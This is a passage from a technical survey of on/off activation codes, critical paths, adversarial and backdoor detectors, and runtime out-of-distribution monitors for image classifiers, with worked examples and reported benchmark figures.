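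Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied linearly gated networks, in which a path is active exactly when the image lies on the active side of one flat boundary per layer. They found that training moves these boundaries to enclose regions where the target function is smooth. They only hypothesize that the same happens in ReLU networks, where the boundaries bend after the first layer and the regions are therefore harder to describe.

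### Results from other groups

The later papers that restate the copied-gate result share an author with the original. The closest outside support comes from *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks* (2022), which compares two ways to choose fixed gates before training the weights. Random gates came from hyperplanes. Pretrained gates came from clustering the training data without labels, using soft k-means, and each gate's value was the probability that an input belonged to one cluster. Generalisation improved much faster with pretrained gates as their number grew, and fewer of them were needed to approach the accuracy of a ReLU network of the same width.

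This supports the claim that the choice of gates matters. But the pretrained gates had graded values, which can hold more information than bits. They also drew on clusters already in the data, so a gate can be useful without reflecting anything a network learned from labels.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) trains ReLU networks normally for a while and then freezes their gates, mainly to make the rest of training easier to analyse. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies which gates a ReLU network will arrive at by comparing small ReLU networks with two gated linear networks, one with gates suited to a linear solution and the other with gates suited to a nonlinear one. The ReLU networks behaved like whichever gated network learned faster. On this account, the on/off states reflect how quickly a solution can be learned as well as the structure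 of the task.

### Gates and weights together

*The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) describes a small task in which a network must output x1 in one context and x2 in another, with both numbers drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A linear network that ignores the context can do no better than (x1 + x2)/2, which leaves half the variance unexplained. If gates turn on a different pathway in each context, linear weights in those pathways solve the task exactly.

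The gates in this example identify the context, but an observer who knew only which pathway was on could not tell which number the network outputs. If the task were reversed, so that the first context required the network to output x2, the same gates would work with the two pathways' weights exchanged.

The path kernel has a similar limit. It depends only on how many active neurons each pair of inputs shares in each layer, so renumbering a layer's neurons changes the codes but not the kernel. Accuracy with copied gates is therefore evidence about how codes are arranged across many images. It gives no reason to expect that a person could interpret one image's pattern or one neuron's bit.

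Copying the gates still leaves the trained weights necessary. To classify a new image, the gating network has to run with all its trained weights, because they produce the on/off states. Supporting the claim that information is "in the gates" rather than in the weights would also require the opposite experiment, which copies the trained weights into the weight network, holds them fixed, and trains new gates. In all four set-ups of the 2020 paper, the weight network instead starts from random weights and learns. If new gates under copied weights also recovered most of the accuracy, there would be no reason to say that the gates, rather than the weights, hold what the network had learned.

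## Critical paths through convolutional networks

A critical path is a small part of a trained network that is enough to produce one prediction, or that matters most to it. Most researchers who look for critical paths study convolutional networks, where the neurons in a layer are grouped into channels. All neurons in a channel apply the same weights, each at a different position in the image. A channel can be on at some positions and off at others, so it has no single on/off state.

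### One gate per channel

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attach a number called a control gate to each channel of a trained image classifier. The network multiplies the channel's output by its gate, so a gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged and a gate of 1.2 amplifies it. The network's weights stay fixed. For each image, the method finds a separate set of gates that minimises

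−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ λₖ, with every λₖ ≥ 0.

Here pᵢ is the probability that the full network gives class i, qᵢ is the probability it gives with the gates in place, λₖ is the gate of channel k, and γ is 0.05. The first term, the cross-entropy, keeps the gated network's prediction close to the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes gates towards zero. Lowering a gate from 1 to 0 reduces the penalty by 0.05, so it lowers the total loss if the cross-entropy rises by less than that. The loss doesn't use the image's true label, so the gates preserve the network's mistakes too.

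All gates start at 1. The method takes 30 steps of gradient descent and clips the gates to between 0 and 10 after each one. It keeps the gates from the step with the lowest loss among those where the gated network still predicts the original class. If there is no such step, it resets all gates to 1. Channels with gates above 0 make up the path. The method joins the gates of all layers into a vector that represents the image, which has about 4,000 entries for the classifier VGG-16.

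Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. With these settings, the penalty alone takes 29 steps to reduce a gate from 1 to 0 if the gate has no effect on the prediction. Stopping a little earlier would leave many more gates above 0, so the size of the path depends partly on when the optimisation ends.

These control gates differ from the on/off states in an ordinary run of a ReLU network because an optimisation sets them after the run, and they depend on the later layers and the final prediction. They also take graded values, and a gate can shut off a channel that was strongly active. Wang and colleagues point out that reducing the gates to bits would discard information about each channel's importance.

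The next table shows how many channels the paths kept on ImageNet photographs. The figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50 come from the paper's supplementary material. In ResNet-50, only the outputs of the 16 blocks have gates.

| Network | Channels kept | Top-five accuracy, full network | Top-five accuracy, path only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 89.99% | 88.54% |
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 78.65% | 77.21% |
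| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | 92.58% | 89.14% |

The most likely class stays the same by design. Two simpler methods, which remove the channels with the smallest weights or activations until the prediction changes, kept between 72% and 93% of channels. Part of the difference may arise because the gates can amplify the remaining channels.

### Removing channels and clustering gates

Wang and colleagues then removed only critical channels from the full network. In VGG-16, removing the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates, which is 0.13% of all channels or about five per image, lowered accuracy by 33.84%. Removing the whole critical path brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers do not report the effect of removing the same number of random channels or of the most active ones, so we can't tell whether the gates rank channels better than a simpler measure would.

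They also clustered images by the gates of one layer at a time. Across the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the clusters generally matched the classes better in layers closer to the output. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in on/off codes, but here the optimisation contributes to it. The optimisation adjusts every gate to reproduce an image's target probabilities, which are similar for images that the network assigns to the same class. The gates can therefore group images by class even in a layer whose own activations do so only weakly.

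Differences within a class are better evidence because the labels do not include them. When Wang and colleagues clustered photographs of tench, a kind of fish, one group mostly showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. They did the same for 100 ImageNet classes and asked human raters which groupings looked more consistent. The raters preferred groupings based on gates in 52% of comparisons and groupings based on activations from the last pooling layer in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest. However, the gates covered every convolutional layer and the activations only one, and viewpoint and background may be easier to recover from earlier layers with either representation.

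### Sufficient paths and paths in use

A path that reproduces the network's output may not be the one the network normally uses. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, trace this problem to the pruning objective, which is to find a small set of neurons that leaves the network's response unchanged. Removing a neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which can switch on neurons that were off.

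Suppose two first-layer neurons, A and B, output 3 and 1. The second layer computes C = relu(A) and D = relu(3B − 2A), and the network outputs C + D. C is 3 and D is off because its pre-activation is −3, so the output is 3. If we remove A, C drops to 0, but D's pre-activation rises to 3 and the output is still 3. B and D therefore form a path that is sufficient for the output. In the intact network, however, B has no effect on the output because D is off, and the output comes entirely from A and C.

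Removing one neuron at a time can mislead. A neuron can look unimportant because removing it does not change the output, even though the intact network relies on it. The test measures the output only after the activations of other neurons have changed in response to the removal.

To show how badly the pruning objective can fail, Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm that repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect and never removes one that is off. When they ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of those kept had been off before pruning. They designed the algorithm to find such paths, so the result shows that the objective allows them but not how often typical pruning methods select them.

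About 8% of the neurons selected by Wang and colleagues' method had originally been off. When Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values between 0 and 1 instead of at 1, the paths matched the originally active neurons much less closely. Starting at 1 means the search begins with the intact network, which seems to keep it near the neurons the network was using. Wang and colleagues' paths are thus mostly plausible because of a starting value whose role they did not discuss.

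### Selecting neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking neurons by their contribution in the intact network. One measure is |a × ∂f/∂a|, where a is the neuron's output and f is the network's response. It estimates how much f would change if the neuron's output were zero. In the example, A and C each score 3 while B and D score 0, so the top-ranked neurons form the path in use.

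Their other measure approximates the Shapley value, which is the average change in the response when a neuron is added to each possible subset of the others in its layer. They compute it with integrated gradients, which average the gradient as activations rise from zero to their actual values. Under both measures, a neuron that is off scores zero. The path consists of the highest-scoring neurons in the whole network, so all of them are 1s in the activation pattern. But choosing them requires magnitudes and gradients, which the pattern does not contain.

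One test restricted the network to a path and generated an image that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, paths with 2% of the neurons produced recognisable figs when the neurons were selected by contribution. Pruned paths produced something like noise, except for those from Wang and colleagues' method with gates starting at 1. This supports the claim that a sufficient path can lack the information that mattered in the image, although the evidence is a few pictures.

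Other tests measured which pixels the paths depend on. Khakzar and colleagues froze every neuron outside the path at its original value. This preserves all the on/off states at the input, so the simplified network is linear near that input and its gradient gives each pixel a weight. They then removed the pixels with the largest weights, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the method found pixels the classifier needs. On CIFAR-10, ranking neurons with integrated gradients gave an accuracy of 0.574, while ranking pixels directly gave 0.741. On photographs of birds, the accuracies were 0.099 and 0.242.

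Grad-CAM, a common method that does not select a path, scored 0.584 and 0.096, so good pixel maps don't require critical paths. The pixel tests support measuring contribution at neurons, but they don't directly compare the two ways of choosing a path, because Khakzar and colleagues considered it pointless to make maps from pruned paths and did not make any.

### Effective paths

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) had already selected neurons by a simpler kind of contribution. Their method starts at the output neuron for the predicted class and works backwards. For each neuron on the path, it multiplies each input by its weight, ranks the products, and keeps the fewest connections whose products add up to at least a share θ of the neuron's pre-activation. The neurons that supply these inputs join the path, and the method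 repeats this step for them.

For example, suppose a neuron without a bias has a pre-activation of 10, the sum of the products 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1. With θ = 0.5, the kept products must add up to at least 5, so the method keeps the connections with products 4 and 3. A neuron that is off contributes a product of 0, so choosing it would not bring the sum closer to 5.

An effective path is binary, since each neuron or connection is either on it or not. Qiu and colleagues can therefore merge the paths of many images by taking their union. They form a class path by merging the paths of all correctly classified training images in that class. The merged path for all classes contained only 13.8% of connections in LeNet (a small digit classifier), 17.2% in VGG-16 and 22.2% in ResNet-50.

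Qiu and colleagues compare two class paths by dividing the number of connections the paths share by the number found in at least one of them. In LeNet, this ratio averaged about 0.5 between digits, but it was about 0.35 between 1 and the other digits and 0.6 between 5 and 8. They suggest that digits with similar shapes have similar paths. If so, some of this structure comes from the images, as it would with random hyperplanes.

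### Detecting adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Wang and colleagues compared the gates of adversarial images with those of the originals. The gates were similar in early layers, but towards the output those of the adversarial images diverged and came to resemble the gates of images from the class the network now predicted. The divergence was hard to see when the attack changed the prediction from tabby cat to tiger cat, because the two classes have similar paths.

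Standard classifiers were trained to separate normal from adversarial images by their gates. All the attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker chose the wrong class in advance. On VGG-16, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 90.5% with one training image per class and 91.9% with five, compared with 84.7% for an earlier method. The best AUROC was 93.45% on ResNet-50 and 78.45% on AlexNet. The detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, so these figures don't show how well it would detect a new one.

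Qiu and colleagues instead measure how much of an image's path lies on the path of its predicted class:

J = |S ∩ Sₚ| / |S|,

where S is the set of connections on the image's path and Sₚ is the set on the class path. If 180 of an image's 200 connections are on the class path, J is 0.9. In LeNet, nearly all normal test images scored close to 1, while most adversarial images scored lower. The score also depends on the size of the class path, because a class path that included every connection would give every image a score of 1.

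For larger networks, the method computes J for each layer and also traces a path from the second most likely class. In an adversarial image, the second class is often the original class, so the second path fits its class path unusually well. The final score is a weighted sum of the similarities for the top class minus a weighted sum for the second class. With a single layer and weights of 1, a normal image with similarities of 0.95 and 0.4 would score 0.55, and an adversarial image with 0.8 and 0.7 would score 0.1.

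Qiu and colleagues learned the weights from 10% of their adversarial images, using a mix of attacks. For untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, AUROC was 92–95% on LeNet, about 85% on AlexNet and about 88% on ResNet-50, with a low of 82% for one iterative attack on ImageNet images. For a targeted attack on AlexNet, AUROC was 94%. In their tests, a linear model on path similarities beat the best classifier on Wang and colleagues' gates for most attacks, and it worked better on attacks missing from the training data. It did slightly worse on adversarial patches and random images. Extracting a full path from AlexNet took 1.4 seconds, compared with 106 seconds for the gates.

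For nearly all attacks on AlexNet, accuracy stopped improving once the detector used the last three layers. These layers are closest to the output, and the score compares the two most likely classes, so the output probabilities may contain much of the same signal. Comparison with a detector that used only those probabilities would show how much the paths add.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern stuck onto an image. Triggered inputs might share a path, since they all have to produce the same answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a detector by Jiang and colleagues that extracts critical paths much as Wang and colleagues' method does. They report that the detector performed well, but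 that neither method's paths can be merged across images, because a channel's importance can differ from one image to another.

*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) looks for backdoors in pre-trained models by generating test inputs that exercise critical paths. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) counts how often each weight lies on a frequently used path and treats abnormally strong paths as signs of a backdoor. Its authors demonstrate this on a network that detects computer intrusions, and they can remove the backdoor without retraining. They acknowledge the need for stronger experiments, including comparisons with other methods on the same data.

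### One neuron per layer

Paths can also reveal abnormal inputs that nobody has tampered with. *PathFinder* (2022) extracts the typical decision paths of small networks and uses them to find outliers, which follow unusual paths. Zhao and colleagues test a broader range of inputs, including adversarial images, images from other datasets, random noise, and "fooling images" that look meaningless but get confident predictions.

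One method uses paths that contain exactly one neuron per layer or, in a convolutional layer, the average of one channel. For a five-layer network, it describes an image with five activation values, keeping their magnitudes rather than reducing them to on or off. For each class, it fits a boundary around the values of normal training images and gives a low score to images whose values fall outside it.

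To find a good path, the method starts with a random one and repeatedly swaps the neuron in one layer for another. It keeps a swap if the new path detects more anomalies while still accepting 95% of normal images. After 5,000 attempts, it stores the path, and it repeats the search until each class has 21 paths. A new image gets a score from each of the 21 paths for its predicted class. If all the paths classify the image the same way, its final score is the most extreme of these scores. Otherwise, it is the median of the scores from the paths in the majority.

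Zhao and colleagues compared this method with Qiu and colleagues' effective paths and with *NPC* (2022), both of which keep several neurons per layer. *NPC* keeps the neurons with the highest relevance, a measure of how much each neuron supports the prediction. Zhao and colleagues tested effective paths with the original similarity score and with their own detector, which they applied to 21 paths drawn at random from the effective path, each with one neuron per layer. The table gives AUROC for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

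| Abnormal inputs | Effective paths, similarity score | Effective paths, Zhao's detector | NPC paths, Zhao's detector | Searched paths, Zhao's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet photographs | 83.01% | 95.94% | 95.76% | 99.33% |
| House numbers | 78.06% | 95.36% | 94.73% | 97.82% |
| Adversarial (Carlini–Wagner attack) | 94.62% | 97.34% | 97.51% | 98.97% |
| Fooling images | 48.39% | 99.60% | 99.38% | 99.89% |

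The similarity score was no better than chance on fooling images. Zhao and colleagues explain that effective paths start from the predicted class, so an abnormal image with a confident prediction can have a normal-looking path. A different detector that used the same effective paths closed most of the gap. On house numbers, changing the detector added 17.3 points, and searching for better paths added another 2.5. The activation values and the way the detector combines them therefore account for more of the success than the choice of path.

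The search also chose the paths using known anomalies and normal images from the test set, which a detector may not have in practice. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the known out-of-distribution images came from TinyImageNet, so the result in the TinyImageNet row is probably optimistic. The search did not use images of house numbers, so they are a fairer test.

Known anomalies mattered more for detecting some adversarial attacks. On ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, when the search used examples from every attack, the detector caught 85.04% of Carlini–Wagner images while accepting 95% of normal ones. The detection rate fell to 30.86% when the search used only images from a simpler attack.

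The search does not require the neurons on a path to be strongly connected to each other or to influence the prediction. A path is therefore a set of useful measurements from different layers rather than a route that information takes through the network. Searching for the same number of neurons without requiring one per layer would show whether the path structure helps.

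## Monitors that store the patterns seen in training

A classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it has learned, often with high confidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the network and warns when a decision may be unreliable. One kind stores the codes of the training images and warns when a new input has an unfamiliar code. Zhao and colleagues needed known anomalies to find good paths, but building this store requires none.

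### The comfort zone

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, developed such a monitor with self-driving cars in mind. After training, they run the training images through the network and record each image's code in one ReLU layer near the output. For each class, they store the codes of the images that the network classifies correctly. The class's comfort zone consists of these codes and every code within Hamming distance γ of one of them. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor warns if the image's code is outside that class's zone.

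Each zone is stored as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart for checking whether a code belongs to a set. Each node tests one bit and has one arrow for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in "accept" or "reject". The diagram stores repeated parts only once, so it can hold a very large set compactly. A lookup takes at most one step per monitored neuron, however many codes the zone contains.

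For a zone that contains only 001, the diagram checks that the first two bits are 0 and the third is 1. To enlarge the zone by one step, the algorithm drops each test separately. Dropping the first gives −01, where the dash stands for either value. Dropping the second gives 0−1, and dropping the third gives 00−. Together they cover 001, 101, 011 and 000. A second step adds 111, 100 and 010. A third adds 110, and the monitor then accepts every three-bit code.

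In the three-neuron network, no input has the code 101, so accepting it makes no difference. The enlargement flips bits without checking whether a small change to an input could flip them.

Decision diagrams can handle about 200 bits in practice. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the largest effect on the class score, which they measure by the gradient. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is the weight connecting the neuron to the class's output. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (*Outside the Box*, 2019) reran the method and found a lower limit. With 40 neurons, building the monitor from 60,000 images took 48 seconds, and checking 10,000 new ones took 17 seconds. With 84 neurons, the computer ran out of memory at 8 GB.

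### What the warnings catch

Cheng and colleagues first monitored the 40-neuron last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier. The classifier misclassified 1.19% of images, or 119 per 10,000. The table converts their percentages to counts per 10,000 images.

| γ | Warnings | Share of warnings that mark an error | Errors caught | Warnings on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 10.70% | 82 | 684 |
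| 1 | 201 | 21.89% | 44 | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 31.66% | 19 | 41 |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 makes a warning about three times as likely to mark an error, but the monitor then catches only 16% of errors, down from 69%. Unfamiliar codes are associated with errors, since 766 images picked at random would include only about nine errors. However, Cheng and colleagues do not compare the monitor with flagging the same number of images on which the network was least confident. The monitored layer feeds directly into the output layer, so the network's own probabilities may contain much of the same information.

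The second experiment used German traffic signs, with 43 classes. The monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. With γ = 0, it flagged 32.92% of images, and the network had misclassified 10.13% of those. With γ = 3, it flagged 4.58%, of which 54.54% were misclassified. These percentages fit a set of 240 images, with 8 errors among 79 warnings at γ = 0 and 6 errors among 11 warnings at γ = 3. One error more or less would change the 54.54% figure by about nine percentage points. The network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 classes, so we can't tell how many stop-sign errors the monitor missed.

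Both experiments used ordinary images from the same source as the training data. They show how well the monitor finds errors on such images, but not whether it would catch a new kind of object, such as a scooter that the network mistakes for a car.

### What a warning guarantees

Cheng and colleagues say their monitor offers a "sure guarantee". The diagram represents the zone exactly, so a warning means that the new code differs in more than γ monitored bits from every code recorded for the predicted class. This holds however the data are distributed. They argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify for driving, where real conditions are likely to differ from the test data, which would undermine any claim based on probabilities.

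The guarantee covers only the code, not the input or the decision. All 60 MNIST images flagged at γ = 2 were ordinary test digits, and the network had classified 41 of them correctly. The guarantee would hold for any network with fixed weights, even one whose codes were unrelated to the classes.

According to Henzinger and colleagues, if the store has converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would add anything to it, a warning proves that the input does not belong to the predicted class. The MNIST store had not converged, because 684 correctly classified digits had codes outside it at γ = 0. Even if a finite test had found no such digits, it would not have proved that the store had converged.

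The network's decision can be wrong even when the monitor gives no warning. At γ = 0, the monitor missed 37 of the 119 errors. Each of these misclassified digits had the same 40-bit code as a training image that the network had classified correctly.

### Tolerating small changes

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) found that monitors raised too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, partly because of slight changes in lighting. A larger γ would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also accept codes that no slight change could produce. Cheng instead calculates the range of values each monitored neuron could take if every pixel, or every value in an earlier layer, changed by at most Δ. The monitor stores a 1 if the neuron stays above its threshold throughout this range, a 0 if it never exceeds the threshold, and otherwise a dash, which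 accepts both.

In the three-neuron network, the point (2, 1) has code 111. If Δ is 0.3, the first pre-activation lies between 0.4 and 1.6, the second between 1.4 and 2.6, and the third between −0.1 and 0.5. Only the third range includes zero, so the monitor stores 11−, which covers 111 and 110, and the nearby point (2, 0.7) triggers no warning. Setting γ = 1, which accepts every code that differs from 111 in at most one neuron, would also admit 110. But it would add 101, which no input produces, and 011, whose region is 0.71 away from (2, 1).

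This construction guarantees that an input triggers no warning if it is within Δ of some training input in every coordinate. A warning therefore means that the monitor doesn't accept the input's code and that the input differs from every training input by more than Δ in at least one coordinate. The second fact is not very informative for photographs, because two pictures of the same scene usually differ by more than a small Δ in at least one pixel, so it would be true of most new images anyway. The calculated ranges can also be wider than the true ones, which makes the monitor accept codes that no permitted change would produce.

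Cheng tested the idea on a network that plans a path from camera images. The original monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images and the new one on 0.125%. At ten images per second, the original averages one false alarm every 16 seconds and the new one averages one every 80 seconds. Cheng reports that the new monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, but does not give the rate. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but also gave few warnings.

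The same paper allows several bits per neuron, so two bits can record which of four intervals a value falls in. With boundaries at 0, 1 and 5, the pre-activations 1, 2 and 0.2 at the point (2, 1) become 10, 10 and 01. At (20, 10), all three values exceed 5 and become 11. The ordinary code is 111 for both points, so the extra bits keep some of the information about magnitude that it loses.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that Hamming distance loses its physical meaning with these two-bit codes. Moving from interval 01 to the next interval, 10, changes two bits, but moving further, to 11, changes only one. Using one bit for each boundary avoids this problem. The four intervals become 000, 100, 110 and 111, and the Hamming distance equals the number of boundaries between two values.

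### Nearest codes in convolutional networks

*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) extends the stored-pattern approach to large convolutional networks. Its detector replaces the decision diagram with a plain list of training codes. It scores a new image by the Hamming distance from the image's code to the nearest training code, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

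A convolutional layer has too many neurons for one bit each, so the method reduces each channel to a single number, either its maximum or its average over all positions. It sets the channel's bit to 1 if this number exceeds a chosen percentile. For example, if four channels have maxima of 0.1, 2, 5 and 0.8, the 50th percentile is 1.4 and the code is 0110. All four channels are on somewhere in the image, so a code based on sign would be 1111. The bits therefore depend on magnitude and no longer identify a linear region. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* stays closer to the on/off states by recording the fraction of positions at which each channel is on, rather than a bit.

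Olber and colleagues describe the percentile in two ways. In the text, they take it across the channels of one image, so every code from a layer has the same number of ones. In the formula, they take it for each channel across a dataset, so the number can vary. The detector might rely on how many channels are strongly active, and we can rule this out only if the first description is correct.

The detector's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of layer and percentile. The *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023) gives results for one layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Fashion-MNIST. With the 30th percentile, the detector separated clothing from handwritten digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. With the 90th percentile, accuracy was 64% for digits and 79% for noise. Olber and colleagues therefore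 try many settings on a validation set of out-of-distribution images, select three to nine layers, and combine the layers' distances or votes. Unlike the comfort zone, their detector needs examples of abnormal inputs.

The final test uses a third dataset to avoid testing on the same kind of abnormal input. The 308 experiments used combinations of seven image datasets, with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The next table gives the AUROC for VGG-16 by training dataset. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's real-valued activations are from the nearest class average, allowing for how the activations vary together. ODIN uses the network's output probabilities. The last column shows a nearest-neighbour method that uses neither network.

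| Training dataset | Binary codes | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Nearest neighbour without a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96% | 99.99% | 98.08% | 99.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.36% | 98.63% | 88.83% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.59% | 88.72% | 91.52% | 82.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.20% | 68.16% | 78.41% | 78.13% |
| STL-10 | 95.20% | 91.04% | 89.13% | 66.83% |
| TinyImageNet | 92.89% | 84.34% | 74.94% | 49.21% |
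| All experiments | 91.37% | 88.36% | 86.50% | 79.56% |

On the first four datasets, the method without a network did about as well as the codes or slightly better. Similarity between the images themselves could therefore explain those results. On STL-10 and TinyImageNet, both collections of photographs, the codes did far better, so the trained network must have contributed something.

The codes' lead over other methods is less secure than the averages suggest. On ResNet-50, their average AUROC was 85.67%, against 85.61% for ODIN. ODIN was nearly nine points ahead on CIFAR-10, and the codes offset this mainly by scoring higher on the two greyscale datasets. Olber and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of settings on each network and used their accuracy in the same experiments to choose which to compare with other methods. Only two of the 16 were more accurate than the Mahalanobis method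 on VGG-16, and seven were on ResNet-50.

On one graphics card, the detector took 8 milliseconds to process an image with VGG-16 and 15 with ResNet-50, compared with 217 and 86 for the Mahalanobis method. Researchers turned to binary activations to save memory, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). Binary codes for 50,000 training images and a layer with 512 channels take up 3.2 MB, whereas 32-bit numbers would need 102 MB.

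Olber and colleagues also argue from theory that on/off bits may be enough. When a ReLU neuron is off for a training image, that image does not change the neuron's incoming weights, so the code shows which part of the network the image helps to train. But the size of each change depends on magnitudes, which the code omits. The argument also doesn't apply well to their own codes, because a channel marked 0 can still be active, and the image can still change its weights.

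### When a new code means a new input

An unfamiliar code is a useful warning only if normal inputs usually have familiar codes. In the MNIST monitor, 92.34% of new images had exactly the same code as a training image. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion codes, and even with γ = 2, each stored code admits only 821. The zones built from 60,000 images could therefore cover at most 0.0045% of all codes, so the high match rate was not a result of the store accepting nearly everything.

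In large networks, where codes are long, He and colleagues found that almost every training image has its own code, so a monitor that requires an exact match would flag nearly every new image. A small tolerance γ would not help much, since even inputs 30 degrees apart differ in about 167 bits in a layer of 1,000 random neurons.

Using the distance to the nearest code avoids this problem, but the distance may only reflect similarity already present in the layer's real-valued inputs. Olber and colleagues do not rule this out, because they do not compare their codes with a nearest-neighbour search on the same channels' real values or with codes from random weights.

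Some abnormal inputs have the same code as normal ones because they lie in the same linear region. The region with code 111 in the three-neuron network is unbounded, so a monitor that has stored the code of (2, 1) also accepts (20, 10) and (2,000, 1,000), whatever the value of γ.

In deeper networks, a monitor can accept an input far from a stored training input but reject one that lies between them. This follows from the folding described in *The Space Between*. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies this folding by comparing straight walks through the input space with the corresponding sequences of codes. In the earlier five-neuron example, if the store contains only the code of (1.45, 1), a monitor with γ = 1 accepts (1.2, 1.85) but flags part of the segment between the two points.

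Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, had related problems while designing a monitor for small devices. They monitored eight values from a CIFAR-10 classifier, including the average brightness of the input, the share of zeros in the first layer and the highest class probability. Their first version used random hyperplanes to turn these values into bits. It flagged 0.27% of images of house numbers but 0.71% of normal images, which is worse than chance. They attribute this to the loss of magnitude in the conversion to bits.

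They then tried a learned 24-bit code and stored five typical examples. Keeping false alarms low required a Hamming radius of 10, and a single ball of that radius covers 27.1% of all possible codes. The five balls together left too few codes outside them for flagging abnormal inputs. Summing differences over many bits can also hide a large change in one measurement. A simple limit on the spread of pixel values caught 82.4% of pictures with severely altered contrast, while summed Hamming distances caught 0.1%.

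The final version stores an allowed range for each number and class, using one bit per boundary. It warns if any number leaves its range, and its results are identical to those of the same checks on unrounded values. With false alarms on about 1% of normal images, it caught 13.6% of images of house numbers. Sateesan and Dushku note that many published detection results assume a much higher false-alarm rate, which they consider too high for safety-critical devices.

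The Mahalanobis method was also run on real-valued features to see whether better measurements would help. With the original eight features, it detected 4.9% of the house-number images. Adding the average activation of every convolutional channel, for 232 features in total, raised this to 5.4%. In this network, the house numbers were hard to distinguish from difficult normal images even before any conversion to bits.

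## Detectors that use graded activation states

On/off codes omit how strongly each neuron responds, so a monitor that checks inputs against stored codes can accept inputs far from anything in the training data. Graded detectors keep some of that information, and their results help show whether leaving it out matters.

An early example is ReAct (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), which caps a layer's outputs before the network computes its class scores. With a limit of 1, an output of 5 becomes 1 and an output of 0.4 stays the same. Capping never switches a neuron off, so the layer's on/off pattern does not change, and any improvement in detection must come from the magnitudes.

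*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports benchmark results for ReAct and many other detectors. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the energy score, which uses only the class scores, had an average AUROC of 89.5%. ReAct, which usually applies the same score after capping the activations, reached 93.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, ReAct did slightly worse, at 90.4% compared with 91.2% for the energy score.

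### A neuron's output and its influence

Liu and colleagues argue that binary states discard useful detail about how a neuron's values are distributed. Their method, Neuron Activation Coverage (NAC), gives each neuron a state between 0 and 1 that combines its output with its influence on the decision. To measure influence, they compare the network's class probabilities pᵢ with an even split over C classes, uᵢ = 1/C:

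D = Σ uᵢ log(uᵢ/pᵢ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when every class has the same probability and grows as the probabilities move away from an even split. Its gradient ∂D/∂z measures how a small increase in the neuron's output z would change D. The neuron's state is

s = 1/(1 + exp(−α z ∂D/∂z)),

where α controls how steeply the state rises from 0 to 1.

If the neuron feeds directly into the class scores with weights wᵢ, the gradient is Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − uᵢ). Suppose there are two classes, the weights are 0.3 and −0.2, and the neuron outputs 2. If the class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.2. With α = 10, the state is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. If another image produces the same output but probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the neuron's bit is still 1, but the gradient falls to 0.05 and the state to 0.73.

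A ReLU neuron that is off has z = 0, so its state is exactly 0.5. Any other state means the neuron is on. A state of 0.5 does not always mean the neuron is off, because a neuron that is on but has no influence on D also has this state.

### How familiar a state is

NAC runs training images through the network and estimates the density κ of each neuron's states, which is high for states that occur often. The coverage of a state s is

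Φ(s) = min(κ(s), r)/r,

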